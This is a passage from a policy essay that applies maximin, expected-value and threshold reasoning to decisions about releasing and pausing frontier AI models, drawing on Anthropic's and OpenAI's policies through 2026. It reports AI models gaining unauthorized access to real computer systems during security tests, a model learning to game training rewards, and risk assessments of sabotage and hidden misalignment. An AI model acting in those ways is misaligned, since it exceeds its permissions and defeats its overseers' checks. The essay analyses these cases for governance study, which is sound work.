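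In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a "core precautionary principle" for environmental policy. Sunstein (2024) repeats his example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. With one option, you will either receive $100 or be shot. With the other, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the chances, you should surely take the second. Gardiner required that the threats be realistic, and thought that climate change qualified because its effects might be catastrophic while the cost of stabilising emissions was manageable.

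He also applied the principle to genetically modified crops, an example that Sunstein says now looks badly out of date. The reply *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether one principle can capture people's intuitions about caution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture them better, and that nobody can sensibly rank these practices from weak to strong.

The difficult requirement is that people care little for the gains. A company would hardly need a principle to justify spending a dollar to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe, but real precautions cost more. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it will probably reduce well-being, though he finds it attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but then an ordinary comparison of costs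 and benefits might lead to the same decision.

His later article suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what you give up by avoiding it. Suppose one option could yield 10 or −5, and another 15 or −6. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is better. That choice is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but silly if that difference is trivial and the extra five points matter a great deal. To judge this, you need to know roughly how large the differences are, but not how likely each outcome is.

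This works well for Model B. Restricting B instead of releasing it gives up 40 points in the safe state and improves the worst case by 9,920. Withholding B altogether gives up another 60 points and improves the worst case by only 80 more. Most people would choose to restrict B, and they would only have to assume that the chance of danger isn't negligible.

### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi thought maximin led to absurd decisions. Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you must fly there, and the plane might crash. Dying in a crash is worse than having a poor job, so maximin requires you to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, you could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

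He objects that maximin lets an unlikely event control the whole decision, no matter how unlikely it becomes. He grants that the rule sometimes gives reasonable answers, but only where expected utility would give much the same ones.

A defender of Rawls can answer that maximin was never meant for this choice, because airlines have long safety records that give the traveller a good estimate of the chance of a crash. Moehler (2018) goes further in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, arguing that the two men disagreed about moral ideals rather than technical points of decision theory, and that whether to allow probabilities when choosing principles for a society was part of that disagreement. This may rescue Rawls's theory of justice, but it is less help to a company deciding whether to release a model.

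Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. You would be foolish to refuse both. If you take the first bet, you are acting as if the candidate had at least an even chance of winning, and if you take the second, as if the chance were at most even. In the same way, someone who uses maximin is acting as if the worst outcome were certain, or nearly so.

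This overstates things a little for Model B. Expected value would also recommend withholding it to anyone who put the chance of danger at 43% or more. Wald showed that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax choice is also the best choice for some "least favourable" set of probabilities. An executive who withholds B on maximin grounds is acting as if the chance of danger were at least 43%, and may find that hard to defend if every tester thinks it is below 2%.

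Sunstein accepts that choices can reveal subjective probabilities, but he denies that this eliminates uncertainty. He notes that somebody could work out probabilities from his two Labradors' decisions about cars and strangers, yet the dogs may still face real uncertainty. He also cites Jon Elster's point that you could get a political scientist to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. For the same reason, Sunstein rejects the common charge that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, since that charge makes sense only if the person has probabilities for the outcomes.

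The disagreement is about whether a probability estimate deserves any weight just because someone would produce it if forced to bet. An estimate about Norway in the year 3000 probably doesn't. For Model B, the testers know something, even if they can't agree on a figure, and it would be strange to ignore what they know. Sunstein himself thinks complete ignorance about probabilities is fairly rare in regulation, and that people can usually at least put bounds on them.

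### When people cannot agree on the probabilities

Under the old principle of treating every state as equally likely, the verdict can depend on how the states are divided. With two states, "safe" and "dangerous", B has an even chance of being dangerous, and withholding it has the highest expected value. If the company splits "safe" into "safe and widely used" and "safe and little used", the chance of danger falls to one in three, although nobody has learned anything about B. Restriction then has the highest expected value, at 13.3 points. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary.

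Working with a range of estimates is often better than settling on a single figure. If the testers' estimates run from 0.05% to 0.3%, they don't need to agree on a figure, because release has the highest expected value throughout that range. A range of 0.1% to 2% doesn't settle the choice between release and restriction, because the better option switches at 0.40%. But it does rule out withholding, which becomes best only above 43%. Sunstein describes a similar method for regulators, called breakeven analysis. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it without waiting for a more precise estimate.

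When the best option depends on which probability in the range is used, a cautious rule is to calculate each option's expected value at every probability in the range and choose the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are −102 for release, 57.2 for restriction and zero for withholding, all at 2%, so the company restricts B. This rule is maximin applied to expected values instead of outcomes. It is less extreme than ordinary maximin because the company never has to act on a probability outside the range, though a single tester's high estimate can still change the verdict by widening the range.

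People may dispute the values as well as the probabilities. Robust decision making, developed at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, is meant for such problems. Analysts run a proposed option through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, looking for those under which it does badly. Then they try to improve the option and test it again. They want an option that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if it is rarely the best.

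A small version for Model B has nine futures. The table shows the expected value of release minus that of restriction, in points, as both the chance of danger and the size of the loss vary.

| Chance that B is dangerous | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 | Loss of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 40 | 39 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 39 | 30 | −60 |
| 1% | 30 | −60 | −960 |

Release is better in six of the nine futures, but never by more than 40 points, and in the worst future it is worse by 960. An analyst would probably start with restriction, then look for a way to recover some of the lost 40 points. For example, the company might give B to vetted laboratories for three months, then release it if nobody has found a way round the filters. The exercise still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the futures. Adding three rows with even smaller chances of danger would make release look much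 safer.

A company can also set an upper limit on risk and refuse to trade it against benefits. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe this as an ordinary part of risk management. An organisation decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, compares the assessed risk with that standard, and reduces the risk until it meets it. In decision theory such a limit is a constraint:

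choose the a with the highest EV(a), among the options whose chance of catastrophe is no more than L

Suppose L is 1 in 10,000 and the chance that B is dangerous is 1 in 1,000. Release is then ruled out, even though it has the highest expected value, and no amount of medical benefit can change that. Restriction is the best remaining option, provided that a loss of 80 doesn't count as a catastrophe.

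Many people seem to find this kind of compromise natural. Sunstein cites research in which people chose how to distribute goods and services. Most rejected both maximizing the average alone and Rawls's focus on the worst off, and preferred to maximize the average with a floor below which nobody could fall.

Applying a limit still requires estimating a probability, and testers who can't tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000 will have trouble saying which side of the limit a model is on. If the limit applies to each model separately, ten models each just under 1 in 10,000 add up to a risk of nearly 1 in 1,000. Ziosi and colleagues note that one general risk standard counts opportunities as well as harms, while a standard written for safety counts only harm to people. A company that takes its limit from the safety standard is choosing to ignore B's medical value at that stage, which may be right.

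### Deciding what counts as the worst outcome

Maximin depends on someone's judgment about which outcomes to list, though it can look more objective than expected value because it uses no probabilities. The table gives withholding a score of zero in both states, as if nothing bad could follow from it. If the table also had a state in which a new epidemic broke out and B's medical research would have helped to contain it, the scores there might be −20 for release, −50 for restriction and −300 for withholding. The worst outcome of withholding would then be worse than that of restriction, and by maximin the company should restrict B.

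An opponent might then point out that somebody could steal B from one of the vetted laboratories, a loss of 9,000 points, which again makes restriction much worse than withholding. The maximin verdict has changed twice, and nobody has had to say how likely either event is. In an expected-value calculation, by contrast, an epidemic with a one-in-a-million chance would lower the score for withholding by 0.0003 points.

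Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic is meant to prevent this. But as Sunstein observes, dismissing a threat as unrealistic means judging its probability. The requirement makes maximin more sensible by reintroducing rough judgements of probability, and the company would need to say how rough they can be and who makes them.

Even Harsanyi's example depends on which outcomes are listed. He assumes that you have no chance of dying in the near future except in a plane crash, and the absurd verdict that you should turn down the Chicago job comes partly from that assumption. If a taxi might kill you in New York, the worst outcome of both jobs is death, and maximin doesn't favour either.

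Delay raises the same problem. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong rule against creating risks forbids every option, including inaction, because every option creates some risk. Waiting often helps, since the company may learn enough in three months to replace a guess with an estimate. But an epidemic could begin in those months, or a rival could release a similar model with weaker filters. A company that uses maximin to justify waiting should therefore give "wait three months" its own row in the table and list the worst that could happen during the wait.

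## How have AI companies decided whether to train, release or pause?

Since 2019, AI companies have published reasons for holding models back, but those reasons rarely look like the tables for Model B. Most often a company argues that a model has reached a threshold, or compares it with an earlier model. Sometimes it weighs benefits against risks, or argues that the worst outcome is bad enough to justify caution even though nobody knows how likely it is. A company can use several of these arguments in a single decision.

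In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly fluent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI gave no probability of misuse when it withheld the model. By November it was reasoning from cases, using the record of the smaller versions. GPT-2 looks harmless today, but the delay had few downsides and OpenAI could learn something from each stage.

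### Anthropic's if-then promise

Anthropic tried to settle such decisions in advance. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained what Anthropic (2026) calls "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model became able to help people create dangerous weapons, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew what more capable models were like.

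Version 1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied on tests chosen in advance to show whether a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic came to think that such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. From October 2024, its staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold to keep the lighter safeguards. If they could not, Anthropic committed in version 2.2 to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

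Other changes made the policy easier to comply with. Version 1 treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. From October 2024 that ability only prompted more testing, because Anthropic no longer thought it called for ASL-3. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists some small lapses from the first year, including a round of tests that it finished three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, to avoid rushing them. That may well have been sensible, but outsiders are likely to be suspicious when a company extends a deadline it has missed.

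In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had not used before. They included filters that block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a weapon, though it had not found that the model could do so. It kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under ASL-2.

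This was a threshold decision with a worst-case default. Anthropic acted as if Opus 4 were above the threshold, without saying how likely that was. Such caution is easiest to defend when it has few downsides. Anthropic later wrote that the burden of putting ASL-3 in place had been reasonable, and most customers had no use for the answers that the filters blocked. Restricting Model B was similar in that respect.

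Earlier the same month, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the model weights from sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process them. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. This argument is plausible, but the company weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

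Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would be a clear event it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it ended up in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But it couldn't argue convincingly that the risk was high either, because passing those tests did not show that a novice could make a weapon. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

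When tests don't show whether an if-then rule's condition is met, the decision depends on the default. With the opposite default, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 under the old safeguards on the same evidence.

### The promise that version 3 dropped

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed ASL-3 security and did not yet have it, the company would pause training any model at least as capable. In version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic turned most of these commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

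In the July 2026 text, Anthropic commits to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. In other circumstances, the company would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one.

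| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | If-then commitments tied to AI Safety Levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Staff must argue that a model is well below a threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two separate thresholds for AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Company plans separated from advice to the industry; regular Risk Reports |
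| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; confirms that the company may pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer staff see the full Risk Report |

The obvious criticism is that Anthropic made a promise meant to hold when keeping it became difficult, then withdrew it before that happened. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi makes a broader version of this objection. He wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a model are likely to rationalise. He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax a rule, since otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one, but he thinks the bar for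 doing so should be much higher than it is, especially when a release is pending.

Anthropic mainly replies that a careful company that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones. It adds that the ambiguous tests weakened its public case for action, that governments had lost interest in safety rules, and that it might be unable to meet the higher standards by itself. It cites RAND's judgement that the strongest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy, but it says it rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

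The company deserves credit for that last point. But its argument about careless rivals depends on predicting what they would do during a pause and how much harm would follow. Anthropic calls the situation "likely enough that we want to prepare for it" and gives no probability. So the company replaced a fixed rule because of an informal expected-value argument that assigned no numbers to the probabilities or outcomes.

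### What Risk Reports require

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each main threat, the company has to describe what its models can do and how it guards against misuse, then assess the remaining risk. It must also weigh the risks against the benefits in a "risk-benefit determination", although its policy provides no scale for comparing the two and no level of risk that would decide the outcome.

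Between reports, Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. This trigger is case-based, since Anthropic can rely on an earlier analysis if the new model is similar enough to one it has already covered. Version 2.2 used a similar comparison to decide when to run full tests, but with numerical thresholds of a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3.4 lets the company decide what counts as "significantly", so people can easily disagree about whether an old analysis covers a new model.

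A similar rule applies to models that Anthropic uses only internally. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that such a model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed.

If Anthropic started using an important model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must describe how Anthropic made that decision and whether the decision still seems reasonable given what it has since learned. These reviews serve a similar purpose to a court's records, but the policy does not require Anthropic to follow its earlier decisions or explain why a new case is different.

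The policy has stricter rules for arguments from marginal risk. Suppose Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk across the industry, but wants to go ahead partly because other companies' models would pose much of that risk anyway. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

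Extra rules make sense here because every company can use the same argument at once. If five companies have similar models, each can truthfully say that withholding its own would leave the other four on the market. All five then release, and the public faces the full risk even though no single release seemed to add much.

Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve it. Unless marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report only after the two executives have approved it. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the executives had to tell both bodies about a decision to deploy a newly tested model before going ahead.

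At least 200 employees see the full report. Outside review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits information a reasonable safety researcher would need. The Trust can also request an outside review, but it had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

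### The first Risk Report

Anthropic's February 2026 report, which dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, rated risks in words rather than numbers. It called the risk that a model would sabotage an organisation relying on it "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk that a model would help well-resourced groups develop new biological or chemical weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic does sometimes make rough estimates of expected damage when deciding which threats to study.

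Anthropic's argument on sabotage relied partly on a comparison with the previous model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic thought its experience with 4.5 was some guide to 4.6 because the two differed only moderately. Opus 4.5 had been poor at hiding scheming when testers tried to provoke it, and its behaviour had not changed in any major way between testing and public use. Anthropic also said that the comparison depends on its models improving gradually, with each generation resembling the last in design and scale. Stating this condition is good practice in reasoning from cases, because a reader can check later whether it still holds.

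Anthropic also used history to decide which threats to focus on. It gave lower priority to kinds of attack that had been rare or less damaging, unless it had a specific reason to think AI would change that.

For its automated research threshold, Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The model did too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Their views are useful because they use the model every day, but they also work for the company that wants to sell it. Anthropic conceded that ruling out this threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

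In a short risk-benefit determination, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low. Remaining a leading AI company allowed it, for instance, to develop safety methods that rivals could copy and to inform governments about what AI can do. Anthropic did not put a value on these benefits, and perhaps it didn't need to, since modest benefits are enough if the risks really are low. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the risk ratings. Anthropic expects the risk-benefit part of its reports to matter more if the risks rise.

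### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later, Anthropic decided not to release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to help secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Amodei later called the model perhaps the most emblematic example of AI's power and risks, with the potential to disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security.

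No threshold in Anthropic's policy required this restriction. The four thresholds covered two kinds of biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking. A year earlier, in version 2.2, Anthropic had listed cyberattacks as a danger to monitor and said it would consider giving some users access before others, and it now did something similar. To support the decision, Anthropic compared the model with earlier ones, which were much weaker at hacking, and described a worst case in which attackers got the model before defenders had repaired their systems. It stated no probability. Restriction was also the best option for Model B under several different rules, so Anthropic did not have to settle on one of them.

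Anthropic handled the danger of misalignment separately. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, included experience with earlier models among its evidence. In its core findings, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, though one that could still sometimes take worrying actions. The company also introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before letting it act as an agent more widely inside the company, according to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. (IST, the Institute for Security and Technology, is a think tank.)

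In June Anthropic found a way to reach more customers by releasing its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block risky tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Someone who had compared only "release" and "restrict" would have missed this option.

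### Model 2 and a formula without numbers

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered a still more capable system called Model 2. The company used it internally and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to thezvi, Anthropic again compared the model with earlier ones, saying that it was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 but that the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The company was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

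For misalignment, the August report has the structure of an expected-value calculation. Anthropic divides the danger into known misalignment, hidden misalignment that shows up across many situations, and hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It then breaks down each kind in the same way:

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

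Anthropic's formula sums the risk over the three kinds, but the company fills it in with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which nobody can multiply. Suppose "somewhat likely" means that safeguards would prevent 60% of the harm. If "very unlikely" means 1%, the product is 0.4% of the full harm. If it means 0.01%, the product is 0.004%, a hundred times smaller. Two readers could therefore agree with every phrase and still disagree about whether Anthropic should be using the model. Thezvi accepts the formula as a way to add up the risk but doubts that anyone can calculate the result.

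Anthropic's individual claims pointed to a very low risk, but it rated the risk "low" because it was less certain than before. In a later document on its Claude 5.1 models, Anthropic attributed its reduced certainty to recent incidents in security tests. Expected value uses the average of the estimates, so greater uncertainty matters only if it raises that average. Moving up a grade because of uncertainty alone is closer to the cautious rule from the last section, which judges an option by the worst probability in a range.

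By August the company had also rewritten its threshold for novel weapons, which had covered AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them. To meet it, a model must now "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says the new wording follows the danger it has in mind more closely. The Next Web noted that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may significantly help such people without meeting the new threshold. In July Anthropic also decided that a model would not cross the AI research threshold if AI was greatly speeding up the work but other factors kept overall progress level. It admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

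Thezvi now takes these policies seriously but not literally. He expects a company to find a way around its threshold if a harmless model crosses it, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as if it had crossed one. He also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what look like good decisions about what to release. If he is right, the companies treat their thresholds as a casuist treats a presumption, which decides ordinary cases but gives way in unusual ones. Outsiders then have to trust the company's judgment about which cases are unusual.

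### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because, as Axios reported, it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Anthropic had made the same kind of argument about Opus 4, that a model should be treated as over a threshold when the company can't rule it out. In September OpenAI definitively rated Astra Critical. Press accounts of the slowdown mention no probability of an attack. A Critical rating does not permanently bar release, and OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public.

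Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind uses "Critical" differently. Its Critical Capability Levels mark the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm without adequate safeguards, so they are closer to OpenAI's High. A reader who doesn't know this could easily think that a Google model at a Critical Capability Level is more dangerous than an OpenAI model rated High.

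The companies also differ in how they account for rivals. OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google and Anthropic may also take rivals' models into account, though Anthropic needs the extra approvals when that is a major factor in its decision.

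None of the three frameworks calls for a board to choose the option with the highest expected value or the one with the best worst case. OpenAI's rules may soon change, since the company began rewriting them after its breach of Hugging Face.

### The pauses after the July incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gained access to real computer systems without permission during security tests. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also paused some of its training, but for longer. Both pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success.

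Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why the company stopped outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused the riskier practice tasks for several weeks. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, one of which was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The document gives no probability that this would happen again and mentions no threshold that the models had crossed.

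Anthropic reasoned from cases, including some of OpenAI's. It began looking for incidents of its own only after OpenAI disclosed one. It then used OpenAI's experience to decide what to repair, because OpenAI's models had defeated a kind of protection that had not failed in Anthropic's incidents. A company with few serious accidents can learn a good deal from its competitors' accidents if they publish them.

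Anthropic tied the restart of training to repairs, resuming most of it once it had built a monitor that could block dangerous actions as they happened. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that some high-risk tasks would stay on hold until staff had reviewed them or improved the monitor. Requiring repairs is easier to apply than a limit on the probability of catastrophe, because staff can check whether they have made a repair. But repairs based on the last accident may not prevent a different one.

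Anthropic had made less publicized decisions of this kind earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing that the model had learned to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. In April it froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty during that time. It took both steps because of what staff had seen in training, and neither required an estimate of catastrophic risk. Going back three days is also a much smaller loss than withdrawing a finished model.

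Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Nolan that "ad hoc decisions to slow down" were not enough. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. OpenAI adopted one small if-then rule, under which its new monitoring tools trigger an automatic pause if staff cannot resolve an alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to conduct an independent investigation. According to Anthropic, the agreement gave METR access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

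### Delaying a model before training it

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

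This resembles a threshold decision in that the passage names two things to improve, the security of the weights and the quality of alignment. But it does not specify how good they must become, or give a probability of disaster with or without the delay. Amodei (2026) had already made the wider argument in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. You can accept that without knowing the exact risk, as long as you think that time spent on safety reduces it and that the delay does more good than harm. But an explicit calculation would try to estimate both of those effects.

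Anthropic's decision to pause alone for six weeks also complicates its case for dropping its old promise, because it had argued that a developer that stopped alone might make the world less safe. The pause is consistent with that argument, since six weeks is much shorter than an open-ended pause and the policy leaves Anthropic free to delay when it chooses. The pause does suggest that a leading company can exercise some caution without waiting for the others, though Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

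Critics thought it was too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that very low risk would require many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is and how much time China would allow, and a better rule for combining the estimates would not resolve this disagreement.

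Amodei now wants the law to impose the rule that his company would not follow alone. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on capability the same day. A rule that binds every company would answer the objection about careless rivals, but the tests would be just as ambiguous.

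### How little of this is formal

In a 2025 study, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies had failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given risk was within those companies' limits. A low score does not prove that a company decided badly, since people can make a good decision under a vague policy.

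A review of open problems by Ziosi and colleagues reached the related conclusion that formal decision techniques remain largely untested for frontier AI. Nobody has published a major decision made using expected value or maximin, so the companies' record can't show that these methods work badly for such decisions. It also can't show that the companies' usual mixture of thresholds and comparisons works well, because the absence of any known catastrophe from the models involved would be likely even if each decision had carried a one in a hundred chance of causing one.

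| Decision | Form of the published argument | Probability stated? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages, 2019 | Worst case, then comparison with the smaller versions | No |
| Anthropic adopts its if-then policy, 2023 | Threshold | No |
| Anthropic activates ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Threshold, with a worst-case default | No |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone, February 2026 | Weighing of outcomes, given what rivals might do | No |
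| Anthropic justifies its continued work in its first Risk Report, February 2026 | Thresholds, comparison with Opus 4.5, and a weighing of benefits | No, ratings in words |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Comparison with earlier models, and worst case | No |
| OpenAI slows the release of Astra, August 2026 | Threshold, with a worst-case default | None reported |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Response to its own incident | None reported |
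| Anthropic pauses some tests and training, summer 2026 | Response to its own incidents and OpenAI's | No |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | A higher standard of safety, without a published threshold | No |

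## How do laws and governments weigh frontier AI risks?

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote most of the rules described above, and legislators have largely let them. The main frontier AI laws of 2025 and 2026 require companies to publish how they will make decisions about dangerous models and to follow what they publish. Legislators have defined disaster fairly precisely but have not specified what probability of one is acceptable.

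### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA's copy of *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

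These numbers measure the severity of a harm but not its probability. In the first example of Model B, release added a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people, or 10 expected deaths. Such an attack is far above the 50-person threshold, but the law gives no figure for when the chance of one becomes "material". A model certain to contribute to 40 deaths would fall outside the definition, even though it would cause four times as many expected deaths.

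The law also lets a company leave out the risk from information that people could find in much the same form in a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT). A company can therefore discount information that is already in textbooks, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. This rules out one of the marginal-risk arguments that companies' own frameworks allow.

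The law leaves companies to weigh the risks themselves. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it sets its capability thresholds. It must review its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. But the law sets no threshold, so a company with a lenient framework can comply by following it. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false statements about its risks. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

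SB 53 may prove more useful to people who reason from cases. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The office will build up a file of accidents and near misses, but other companies will see little of it. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated summaries, starting in 2027. Anthropic could not have used a yearly total to work out what to repair after OpenAI's break-in this summer.

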